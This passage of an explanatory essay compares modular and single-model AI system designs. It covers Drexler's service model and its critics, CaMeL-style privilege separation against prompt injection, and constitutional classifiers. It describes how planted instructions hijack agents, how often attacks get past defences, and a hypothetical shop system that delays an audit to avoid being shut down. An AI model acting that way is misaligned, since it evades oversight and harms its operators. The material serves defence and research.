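| Evaluation | All skills, since any of them may have changed | Each changed part, then the whole system |
| Serving | One model to load and scale | Separate versions, capacity and start-up times |
| Finding the cause of a failure | Compare versions of the model and its training data | Read what passed between parts, then swap versions one at a time |
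| Rollback | Restore the old weights and lose all eight improvements | Restore one part, if the others still work with it |

With one model, the teams compete for shares of the training mix. If the mathematics team's share of a fixed budget rises from 10 to 15 percent, the other seven teams lose 5 percentage points between them. They also share the risk of a failed release. If each of the eight teams' improvements has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a fault serious enough to withdraw the release, the chance of a withdrawal is 34 percent. The laboratory can test each change in a smaller run first, but the changes may interact when combined in the full run.

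Separate components remove much of this competition but require joint tests. *CAFE* (2026), a method for evaluating compound systems, starts from the problem that even a modest pipeline has very many possible configurations, such as 1,024 for five components with four options each. An engineer who changes one component at a time from a fixed starting point needs only 16 tests, but will miss any pair of options that work well only together. Each test must also be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance.

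*Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (Prasad, 2026) reports measurements from the software company Salesforce, where one request to an AI agent typically leads to two to four model calls. When the models were already loaded and ran in parallel, coordinating them added 45 to 80 milliseconds to a response of 5 to 8 seconds, or less than 2 percent. Running the same calls in sequence added 1.5 to 3 seconds.

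After an idle period, the model that prepares text for searching took about 30 seconds to start and the dialogue model about 150. The dialogue model started only after the first, so the user waited about three minutes. Salesforce cut this to about 65 seconds by loading the later models as soon as a request reached the first one.

Salesforce can also switch a model's version by editing a configuration file, and it can test a new retrieval model on live traffic without changing anything else. Prasad reports that this cut the model-testing cycle from weeks to hours, but elsewhere says it fell from two or three weeks to two or three days. These are the company's own figures, and they compare its new infrastructure with its old one, not several components with a single general model.

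When a system with several components fails, an engineer can at least see what passed between them. If five components changed in a release, replaying the failed request with one old version at a time takes five runs. If the fault appears only with a certain combination of old and new versions, there are 32 possibilities. Agents make replays less reliable. *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026) notes that a defect in ordinary software is usually reproducible, whereas an agent's outputs vary and can call tools, write to memory and change outside systems. An engineer may therefore have to restore the old memory as well as the old model, and repeat each replay several times.

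Rolling back a component can fail for the same reasons as upgrading it, since other parts may have adapted to the new version. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) proposes replacing a component in stages. The new version first passes a compatibility check and a test in isolation. It then runs in "shadow", processing requests without controlling the result. If it does well, the operator activates it under set conditions, monitors it and keeps the old version ready. The study also estimated what each stage contributes by shortening the sequence, but it recalculated the outcomes of most shortened versions from recorded runs instead of running them.

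### Command A's parallel teams

Cohere combined the two designs by dividing training among teams and delivering a single model. Its *Command A* (2025) describes the process in unusual detail.

Cohere first trained one model to follow instructions. Separate teams then turned copies of it into the six expert models that Cohere merged. Each team chose its own data and training method. For example, the mathematics and code teams could use rewards that a program checks, while the safety and multilingual teams used pairs of better and worse answers. Cohere says it tracked 500 evaluation metrics and that this would have been much less practical with a more centralised organisation.

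The teams still had to coordinate, because one expert could damage another's skills in the merged model. Cohere calls this a collision and looked for collisions by leaving out one expert at a time. Some collisions came from small differences in style or formatting between the teams' data. To prevent them, each team added some data from the other fields to its own training. Cohere found that consistency among the experts mattered more than how good each one was. Choosing the candidates with the best reasoning scores sometimes made the merged model worse. Wu and colleagues found the same problem in chains of models.

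Testing became the bottleneck. Cohere set each expert's share in the merge by hand, through trial and error. A larger share usually improved the merged model's performance in that expert's field, but the losses elsewhere were hard to predict. If six shares can vary in steps of 10 percentage points, there are 3,003 possible merges. Creating one takes little compute, but scoring them all on 500 metrics would produce about 1.5 million results.

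Command A is a partial exception to Conway's rule, since several teams produced one set of weights with no visible boundaries between the teams' work. The formatting collisions suggest that gaps in the teams' communication still affected the product. The benefits for Cohere's organisation are self-reported, and the company didn't train a comparable model with one central team.

### How scaffolds age

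Engineers often write code or instructions to compensate for a model's weakness. For example, if a model always writes dates in the American order, an engineer might add code that swaps the day and the month. If the next model correctly puts the day first, that code will turn 3 April into 4 March. An outdated instruction to check each answer three times does less harm, but still wastes tokens and time.

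In 2015, Sculley and colleagues described an early version of this problem, which they called a correction cascade. A team that has a model for one task may train a second model to correct its output for a slightly different task, and then a third to correct the second. Eventually, improving any one model can make the whole system worse, which blocks further progress. Sculley and colleagues recommend teaching the first model to handle the different cases itself, or building a separate model.

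Old code can also be dangerous when nobody expects it to run. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

*QUIVER* (2026) reports that a team removed a component from a working product. The researchers measured how much each stage of a pipeline varied when it received the same input repeatedly. The reranker varied about twice as much as the next most variable stage, but the model that wrote the answers smoothed out most of that variation. The team tried the pipeline without the reranker, found no loss of quality, and removed it permanently. Answers then became better and more consistent, and each query needed one fewer model call. Tests of the reranker alone would have shown it working as intended. *QUIVER* doesn't establish that the reranker had ever helped, so it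 may never have been needed, rather than having become unnecessary later.

The helper tools that earlier Claude models used to play Pokémon are a clearer example of scaffolding becoming outdated, since Fable 5 finished the game with a minimal scaffold. But new models can also need new scaffolding, such as Claude Code's instruction to Opus 5 to start subagents only on request.

A scaffold can even become more useful as models improve. The team that Jwalapuram and colleagues built by hand helped GPT-5 but not the older GPT-4o. Code that enforces permissions doesn't become obsolete with better models, because its purpose isn't to make up for a weak one.

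A laboratory therefore has to test its scaffold again with each new model. Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly removing one input at a time and measuring the effect, and the same method works for prompts, checkers and tools. The results are misleading when two parts do the same job. If two checkers catch the same error, removing either one appears harmless, even though removing both would let the error through.

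### Building a part or buying it

A laboratory can get a component with a clear interface from an outside supplier. The economist Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why companies exist if people can buy any service on the market. He answered that using a market has costs, such as finding a supplier, agreeing on terms and checking the work. A firm does a job itself when managing it inside costs less than using the market.

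*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the parts of an AI system. A module should grow until coordinating one more thing inside it uses as many resources as dealing with another module. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies this reasoning to firms that sell specialised AI products, for example to accountants. Customers used to buy a complete package because connecting separate services was expensive. If an agent can connect them cheaply, customers have less reason to pay for the package.

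Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, turn this into a model of costs. Developers have to maintain 190 connections if each of 20 services connects directly to every other, but only 20 if all the services use a shared protocol. The saving lasts only if checking the results still takes little work as more services contribute to a task. If a checker has to compare every service's output with every other's, checking adds back the work that the protocol saved. Klein and Wieczorek haven't tested the model's predictions, and they founded a company that sells this kind of infrastructure.

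Cheaper coordination could also favour larger organisations. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, give an example in which the most productive size of a firm is

m = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

where y measures how well its workers, human or AI, coordinate. At y = 0.75 the best size is 6 workers, at 0.9 it is between 16 and 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. At 1 or above, a larger firm is always more productive per worker. Greater skill at the work itself raises output but leaves the best size unchanged. Coase's argument therefore doesn't predict by itself whether AI will break companies up or enlarge them. It depends on whether coordination improves more between firms or within them.

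In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) raise a different objection, that responsibility may stay in one place even when the work is easy to move. They distinguish the interface boundary, where a user's request enters and is routed, from the accountability boundary, where someone keeps the evidence, reviews the result and answers for it. Whether the accountability boundary can move depends on how much it costs to check the work and whether a contract or professional rule allows responsibility to pass to someone else.

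Extracting figures from invoices is easy to buy as a separate service, because anyone can compare the figures with the documents and the seller can guarantee their accuracy. Signing off a company's accounts is harder to buy this way, because the conclusion depends on judgement and a record of evidence, and the auditor remains responsible whichever software did the calculations. For some jobs, only part of the work can be bought separately. A law firm can buy a drafting tool, for example, but its lawyers still answer for what they file in court. Hydari and Muzaffar support these predictions with illustrations and say that they haven't tested them.

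They also warn of "rule debt", which builds up when an organisation's rules move out of its official systems and into prompts. Suppose the online shop's refund system used to require a manager's approval for any refund above 200 francs. An engineer replaces it with an agent and writes the rule into the agent's instructions. Another engineer later shortens the instructions to save tokens and deletes the rule. Unless the shop gives its prompts owners, version histories and tests, as it would for other software, the agent could issue a refund of 5,000 francs without a manager's approval before anyone notices the change.

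## Whether many narrow services can replace one general agent

If a business can buy each kind of AI work separately, it may never need one system that does everything. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) bases its account of advanced AI on this idea. It describes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that together can do any task, although no single system has to do them all. Earlier writers on superintelligence had mostly imagined a single agent that improves itself until it far surpasses people, then pursues a goal of its own.

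In a 2019 summary of Drexler's report, published under the same title, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defines a service as an AI system that does a particular task within fixed limits on its results, its resources and the time it takes. Drexler's main example is translation. An excellent translation system may need to know a lot about history, chemistry and psychology, but its job ends when it has produced the text.

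Drexler's argument has four premises:

1. Many bounded services can supply general capability between them.
2. Developing a new service is itself a task that services can do.
3. Specialised services are more efficient than one system that does everything.
4. Nobody therefore needs a single agent with long-term goals, and the risk from such agents falls.

### Services that build services

A fixed set of services would fail on any task its developers hadn't foreseen. To address this, Drexler proposes automating the development work. One service interprets a customer's request, others propose and build a system to meet it, and still others test the system and monitor it after release. None of these services has to modify itself, because the new ability belongs to the new system.

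Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a floor and the services as tiles. A request that an existing service covers gets a quick answer. A request that falls in a gap between services goes to a broader, slower service that can train a new system for it, and if that fails, to services that do AI research.

This design also separates learning from acting. A self-driving car can drive without learning anything itself, while its manufacturer trains the next version on data from the whole fleet. A thousand cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one car, and the manufacturer can test the new version before any car uses it.

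Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, accepts that services may do most skilled jobs before any single system can do them all, but doubts that they can work together without a general agent. Something has to choose and combine services for an unfamiliar task. That overseer would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long plans, so it would closely resemble the agent the design was meant to avoid. Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the overseer can also be built from bounded services, which leaves them disagreeing about how well such an overseer would perform.

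Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put a similar dilemma to Drexler. He argued that either the separate services lack the most important part of intelligence and don't matter much, or one of them contains it and poses the whole problem of making a general agent safe.

### How finely tasks divide

Drexler's case for specialisation starts from human organisations. Chemists and accountants train separately because most of what each learns has little to do with the other's work. Drexler expects machines to follow the same pattern, and compares them to vehicles. Just as engineers leave passenger seats out of a racing car when optimising it for speed, they should leave route planning out of a translation system when optimising it for quality and cost.

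Ngo replies that many tasks don't divide this way. While writing about Drexler's theory, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of it in mind, constantly revise that impression and draw on unrelated background knowledge. It is hard to see how one service could understand the theory and another write the essay. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, building them once, in one system, may take less work.

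Shah objected that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end had overtaken systems that engineers assembled from separate parts. Shah therefore expected integrated systems to replace services task by task, although services would come first because they need less computation. In emails that Shah published, Drexler answered that a single agent only seems simpler because its workings are hidden, and that it still has to do everything the services would do.

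That reply shows that a general agent needs complicated machinery, but not that engineers should design the machinery or that people should be able to read what passes between its parts. Ngo accepts modules but objects to requiring that people can understand their roles, since training may find better divisions that people can't understand. Drexler cites a translation network in which thousands of small "experts" came to specialise during training, but these were blocks within a single mixture-of-experts network, not separate services.

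In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson sees the dispute as one about "lumps", sets of tasks that one system can do much more cheaply than several could. If the lumps are small, so are the services, and none has enough scope to be very dangerous. Hanson thinks Drexler's critics exaggerate the size of the lumps. He argues that Marx and Engels were wrong to expect capitalism to produce a few giant monopolies, and that beginners in programming are wrong when they expect, as they often do, that one large unstructured program will be easy to write. He also argues that AI systems of much greater scope will need more internal structure than today's.

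Evidence from speech and driving doesn't settle how large the individual components of an AI system need to be. Chains of separate speech models still compete with models that handle audio directly, and Waymo's production system for driverless taxis combines end-to-end training with readable intermediate stages. However, Waymo has also built an experimental driving model from Gemini, which Google also sells as a chatbot. Five years earlier, Drexler had thought it implausible that training a single system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving.

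### Economies of scope and the shared base model

Economists have a term for Hanson's lumps. A producer has economies of scope when making two products together costs less than making them separately:

C(A and B) < C(A) + C(B)

A bakery that already has an oven for bread can add cakes cheaply, but it buys its flour and telephone service from other firms because they specialise in supplying them.

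Drexler wrote in 2019, just before foundation models became the usual starting point for AI products. These models are trained on very broad data and then adapted to many uses. At the time, it was still reasonable to imagine training a separate network for each job. As training became more expensive, separate training became wasteful, because each network would have to learn language and common sense again.

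Suppose a company wants AI for n tasks. Training a separate system for each costs $20 million. Alternatively, the company can train one general model for $1 billion and adapt it to each task for $1 million. In millions of dollars, the two totals are

20n and 1,000 + n

The general model is cheaper for 53 or more tasks. For 1,000 tasks, it costs $2 billion, while the separate systems cost $20 billion. The company also gets its thousandth service almost as soon as its first, whereas Drexler's picture suggests automation would spread gradually from one task to the next.

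A specialised model can still be worth building once the general model exists, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. If a small translation model costs $1 million to make and saves half a cent per request, it recovers its cost after 200 million requests. A popular translation service would handle that many requests, but a tool for drafting a village's planning notices would not.

The economic analogy therefore favours one general model for training and, for some high-volume jobs, specialised models in use. Estimating the size of either effect would require cost figures like the invented ones above. The analogy also doesn't determine the number of companies or systems. Coase's question of what a firm should do for itself is separate from how many models the work needs, since one company can run thousands of services on a single set of weights, and one product can combine models from several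 companies.

A shared base model also changes the safety argument. Drexler relies on diverse services to check one another, and argues that diversity makes secret cooperation between them fragile. A proposer and critic built from the same model are more likely to miss the same problems. On the other hand, only a few companies can afford to train the best base models, so regulators would have fewer places to inspect.

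### Tools against agents

Even if bounded services can do every task, customers may prefer something that acts for them. In the early 2010s, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents. A tool calculates which action would score best on some measure and shows the result to a person, while an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought a very capable tool would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

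The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will outcompete tool AIs because human involvement slows a system down and can make its decisions worse. By Amdahl's law, if a person's checks take half the time of each decision in a trading system, making the software infinitely fast will only double the speed. In "advanced chess", where each player uses a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. From about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponent made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

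Drexler accepts this for fast, tactical decisions such as missile defence. He thinks strategy is different because it leaves time to think and the stakes are higher. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options, and a leader can pick one quickly. Ngo doubts that leaders would keep this role for long. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on the AI's advice, the company has little reason to keep a human in the job, and it may give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

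Gwern's other reason is that acting helps a system learn. Suppose a laboratory wants to find, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a material fails. Testing temperatures at random would take on the order of a thousand tests, while always testing the midpoint of the remaining range would take ten. AlphaGo likewise began by imitating human games but became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions human players had never reached.

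Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose only to answer questions. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof covers only performance, not the cost of training the agent or the harm it might do along the way.

Drexler's proposal includes some services that are agents with limited tasks, so it avoids these arguments, which are strong against a plan to build only tools. For example, a system that chooses ten temperatures to test, runs the tests, reports the result and then stops has acted and selected its own data. Gwern shows that a system can benefit from acting, but not that it needs a goal that continues after the task ends.

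Language models have since made the line between tools and agents easier to cross. They acquired much of their knowledge by predicting existing text, which is how one would train a tool. Gwern observes that GPT-3, trained only in this way, could already imitate agents well. A developer only has to add a loop and some tools to make such a model act. A planning tool might even recommend this step, because, as *Tools want to become agents* points out, a planner looking for the best use of its owner's resources will find that it is one of them.

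### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Drexler's case for safety contains two separate claims: that no individual service has dangerous long-term goals, and that the assembled system has none either.

The argument about optimisation supports the claim about individual services. A translation system that made plans for next year would waste computation, so training that penalises waste should remove that planning. Shah objects that this argument barely applies to systems that learn or plan while in use, or that have an external memory.

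Drexler argues from game theory that a system assembled from rational agents need not behave like one rational agent, because its members can compete and criticise one another. This refutes the claim that the parts must merge into a single agent. It doesn't show that they won't merge, and a developer can connect them so that they act as one.

In the comments on Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai suggested that an easy way to do it is to connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connect both to the internet. Suppose the online shop does this to increase its profit. Every Monday, a short program starts a cycle in which a planner writes some possible plans, a forecaster estimates the profit from each, and an executor carries out the plan with the highest estimate. Each service stops when it finishes its task.

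| Plan | Profit this week | Forecast of later profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make it easy to cancel a subscription | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Hide the cancellation page | 100 | 1,200 | 1,300 |
| Delay an audit that might lead the shop to shut the system down | 90 | 1,400 | 1,490 |

The executor delays the audit. The system has given up some profit this week to keep itself running, even though no part has self-preservation as a goal and each part's job lasts less than a week.

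The long-term goal comes from the way the parts fit together. If s is the shop's present situation, the system chooses the plan a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + V(s′)

where r is this week's profit, s′ is the situation the plan leads to, and V(s′) is the most profit the shop could make from then on. The mathematician Richard Bellman showed in the 1950s that if V is accurate, choosing one step at a time by this rule gives the highest total over the whole period. A series of bounded choices can therefore amount to one long-term plan. Tests of the planner, forecaster and executor could find each of them working perfectly.

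Shah replied to Dai that the dangerous subgoals in such a system are in the plan, not in the service that wrote it, which should make them easier to find. A manager who read "delay the audit" could reject it. The shop could also add a service that predicts which plans people would disapprove of. Dai worried that someone in a hurry would remove the step that makes plans readable and have the planner write for the executor alone. Separate services let people intervene only if the operator keeps such steps in place.

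Drexler doesn't deny any of this. In his 2019 report, he warns that connected services could develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors". He also writes that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that someone will probably build a general agent unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that by then people will have very capable services to help contain it. Dai questioned whether there would be enough time, since anyone with those services could use them to build the agent immediately.

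Ngo concludes that if general agents are the likelier cause of catastrophe, even modest research progress on making them safe can be worth more than large progress on a less likely cause. Cutting a 50 percent risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5 percent risk by nine tenths removes only 4.5. The comparison depends on the two starting figures, which Ngo offers as illustrations, not estimates.

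### Open agencies and Scientist AI

In 2023, Drexler restated the proposal as *The open agency model*. An open agency resembles an organisation more than a mind. People guide it and delegate planning and implementation to AI systems whose roles are visible. According to Drexler, a goal-driven agent may resist a change of goal, whereas a planning model treats a goal as a prompt and will plan for a different one if someone enters it.

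That is true of the planning model but may not be true of the agency. One reader replied that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many parts, yet their goals can be notoriously hard to change. In the shop, a manager could give the planner a new goal in seconds, but last month's plans might already have tied up the budget and delayed the audit. The reader also noted that an organisation of well-meaning people can still drift towards results that none of them wants.

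In *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler called the 2019 report's approach "additive rather than subtractive". The report was meant to widen the discussion, and it assumed that agents pose a danger. Drexler wrote that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". This position is weaker than the one many critics had attacked, because it presents services as a safer option that people can choose but does not predict that they will choose it.

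Drexler's 2025 and 2026 essays focus more on institutions and incentives. According to a summary of *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, he still opposes treating AI as a single agent, and he recommends changing incentives so that rivals gain from broadly beneficial outcomes. The summary also lists questions the essays leave underexplored, including when people would still want agents and how far economic power will concentrate. Gwern's argument and the cost of foundation models bear most directly on these two questions.

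In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and several co-authors proposed another alternative, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with an explicit measure of uncertainty. Researchers could use it to speed up science, including research on AI safety. It could also serve as a guardrail that assesses what an AI agent is about to do.

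Drexler would limit each system's task, while Bengio and his co-authors would allow very broad understanding and remove the system's goals. Their proposal avoids Ngo's objection that understanding doesn't divide into services. Gwern's objection still applies, because a system that can't choose its own experiments may learn more slowly than one that can. The problem of assembly also remains. The shop's forecaster only answers questions, so a Scientist AI could take its place, and better answers would make the combined system more effective at delaying audits. The design can make the model safer, but its operators also have to control what they connect to it.

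### What laboratories sell now

In *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credits Drexler with sensing, before ChatGPT existed, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than one inscrutable agent. Current products match some of Drexler's expectations better than others.

| What Drexler expected | What laboratories sell |
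|---|---|
| Separate systems, each trained for a fairly narrow task | A few general models that customers use for most tasks |
| Services that coordinate other services | Orchestrators that give limited tasks to subagents, with up to a thousand agents in one run |
| Learning kept apart from use | Models whose weights normally stay fixed in use, and new versions trained centrally |
| Services that develop new services | Agents that create a new subagent by writing it a prompt |
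| Little practical need for general agents | General agents, which Bengio and his co-authors call an increasing focus of the leading companies |

Drexler was largely right about how AI systems would run but largely wrong about how developers would train them. In November 2026, a thousand agents rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in computer-checkable form. Each worked on limited parts of the job, as a service would, but they were all copies of one general model. DeepSeek did train specialists for V3.2, but then used them to teach a single general model. Developing a new service has also become much easier than Drexler imagined, since an orchestrator can often do it by writing a paragraph of instructions, with no training.

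Drexler's safety argument assumed that training would limit what each service could do. In his view, an efficient translation system would be harmless partly because it had never learned to plan. But a subagent that translates help pages today runs on a model that can also write code and look for security flaws. Its instructions and permissions restrict it to translation, so a mistake in either could make its other abilities available.

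## Safeguards built by separating components, and their price

When one general model fills most of the roles in a system, developers who want to limit a component usually have to do so from outside the model. They can withhold tools or data from the component, add classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, or break the work into steps that people can check. Each method adds a barrier that a single model lacks, but has at least one drawback: it stops the system from doing some tasks, uses more computation or takes up people's time.

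### CaMeL and the separation of privileges

An email assistant reads text from strangers and can also send messages. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's text as one stream of tokens. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that stream and ignore them in another.

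Privilege separation prevents the component that reads untrusted text from acting and keeps that text away from the component that acts. Willison proposed a version for language models in 2023, with a "privileged" model that has tools and a "quarantined" model that has none. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds a program that tracks where each piece of data came from.

Suppose a user asks her assistant to find Bob's address in her latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

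1. The privileged model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends him the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. The interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model, which must return an email address and nothing else.
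4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the rule for the sending tool. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask her to approve it.

Nothing written in the email can add a step, because the privileged model finished the program before any model read the email. The email can still affect the address that the quarantined model returns, so the interpreter checks the tag before sending. This protection comes from ordinary code and doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. Willison considers that essential, because a detector that stops 99 percent of attacks still lets attackers search for the other 1 percent.

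The design can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing the program, so a small quarantined model could do it on the user's computer. The company that runs the privileged model would then never receive the email.

CaMeL controls the system's actions but doesn't check whether what it reads is true. If an email gives the wrong time for a meeting, a summary of it may repeat the mistake. Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. If the rules are too strict, the user gets so many approval requests that she may start agreeing to all of them.

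*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) does some of the checking before the program runs. The system maps every path the program could take and labels each value with its source. A value that depends on several sources gets the label of the least trusted one. Verification software then checks whole paths against rules, such as one requiring approval before the system disconnects a computer from the network.

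If a rule allowed messages only to trusted addresses, the program in the email example would fail verification before the system used any tool. The verifier would return the path that broke the rule, and the privileged model could try again, perhaps by looking up Bob in the user's contacts. The map can include paths that would never occur in practice, so the verifier may reject some safe programs.

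### The tasks that separation loses

CaMeL deliberately withholds information from the planner, whereas ordinary handoffs lose it by accident. The planner therefore can't change course when a file contains something unexpected. Developers also have to document the form of every tool's results, because the planner needs this in advance.

AgentDojo, a common test of these defences, has 97 harmless tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) found that an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61.9 percent of them without a defence and 30.9 percent with CaMeL. They gave CaMeL's planner three attempts to write a working program instead of the usual ten, and they cite a score of about 35 percent from the original CaMeL paper. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an agent with CaMeL solved 29 of the 97 tasks, or about 30 percent.

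According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), running GPT-4o with CaMeL also took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task as running it without a defence. A typical task would therefore cost nearly three times as much, whatever the ratio between input and output prices.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks in which an orchestrator directs four specialised agents. Giving every agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

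Protecting each agent separately doesn't guarantee that the whole team is safe, so Peters-Gill and colleagues also built a version for teams. It gives each agent its instructions through one channel and untrusted data through another, and the interpreter prevents the two from mixing. The team version lowered the success rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

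Separation is harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the planner can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare in advance for likely situations, such as a cookie banner or a browser that is already open. As the plan runs, quarantined models examine the screen to answer yes-or-no questions written into the plan. The average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran.

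The system kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. The plan limits the possible actions, but the answers about the screen still determine which branch runs. A wrong answer can therefore lead to an action planned for a different situation.

### Letting a little information through

Later systems recover many of the lost tasks by allowing some communication between the component that reads and the one that acts. In Twin Agent, Hu and colleagues' system, an Explore Agent reads everything but can't take privileged actions, while a Safe Agent acts but can't see the untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at the Safe Agent's progress and may send a short hint about what to do next. Hints were limited to 200 characters on AgentDojo and 100 in the other tests.

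The online shop's invoice bug shows why even a short hint is useful. Under strict separation, the agent that repairs the code can't read the customer's complaint, so it doesn't know what to repair. The hint "Totals are wrong for payments in francs; check the currency conversion" fits within 100 characters and lets the agent start with the conversion code.

Hu and colleagues tested this on 232 real software bugs after adding hostile instructions to the bug reports. The table compares those results with AgentDojo's. The strict design was CaMeL on AgentDojo and, for the software bugs, a pair of agents in which the reader sent the actor no messages.

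| | No separation | Strict separation | Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks solved | 61.9% | 30.9% | 62.9% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 41.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Software bugs fixed | 61.2% | 0.0% | 62.5% |
| Software attacks that succeeded | 97.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Twin Agent matched the undefended agent overall, but its AgentDojo results varied by area. Its success rate fell from 90.5 to 66.7 percent on workplace chat and rose in the other three areas. On software bugs, it cost about twice as much per task as a single agent.

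Twin Agent also lacks CaMeL's guarantee. Its security depends on a detector that screens each hint and on the assumption that a short hint rarely has room for a persuasive attack. Of the attacks that Hu and colleagues tailored to the design, 4.7 percent succeeded. Developers can choose how much risk to accept by adjusting the length limit, since longer hints help the Safe Agent solve more tasks but also give an attacker more room.

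Other systems have narrowed the gap. *SecureClaw* introduced a defence that keeps the usual loop of calling a tool and reading the result. It completed 59 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL.

In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) split an agent on the open-source platform OpenClaw into one that reads and one that acts. They tested the pair on 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent. Most of the protection came from the split, which on its own reduced the number of successful attacks to two. Keeping one agent but converting the text to a structured format left 92, and doing both left none.

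### Classifiers around a model

Privilege separation protects users from strangers' text, but it does nothing when the user asks for something dangerous, such as help with a biological weapon. Developers use classifiers to screen a model's requests and answers for this.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small models. They increased the computation needed to run the protected model by 23.7 percent. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals.

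In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) present a version that uses much less compute. They first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the question, since an answer can be hard to judge without it. This was more accurate but used 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front, so that the larger one read only the exchanges that the smaller one flagged.

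Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that reads the protected model's own internal signals. For each token, the probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers that the model's layers produce while processing the token, w and b come from training, and σ converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. The system averages the scores over recent tokens so that one unusual word doesn't stop an answer. The model has to calculate h anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

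| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last two figures follow from how often each system uses the large classifier. The small classifier uses a third as much compute as the large one and passes on about 10 percent of exchanges, so the pair uses about 43 percent of the compute needed to run the large one on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5 percent, so the final system uses about an eighth as much compute as the pair. If the previous generation in this comparison used about as much compute as the 2025 classifiers, the final system adds less than 1 percent to the compute needed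 to run the model.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025, but their table lists 0.073 percent for the previous generation, and two of the designs that use more compute refused fewer requests than the final one. The evidence of better protection is also thin. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and five in 569,000 on the version with two classifiers. At the two-classifier version's rate, we would expect one or two in 198,000 attempts.

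Because dangerous requests are rare, most refusals can be mistakes even when a system refuses very few requests. Suppose 10 requests in a million are dangerous and the system refuses all of them. If it refuses 0.05 percent of all requests, it refuses 500 in a million, and 490 of those are harmless.

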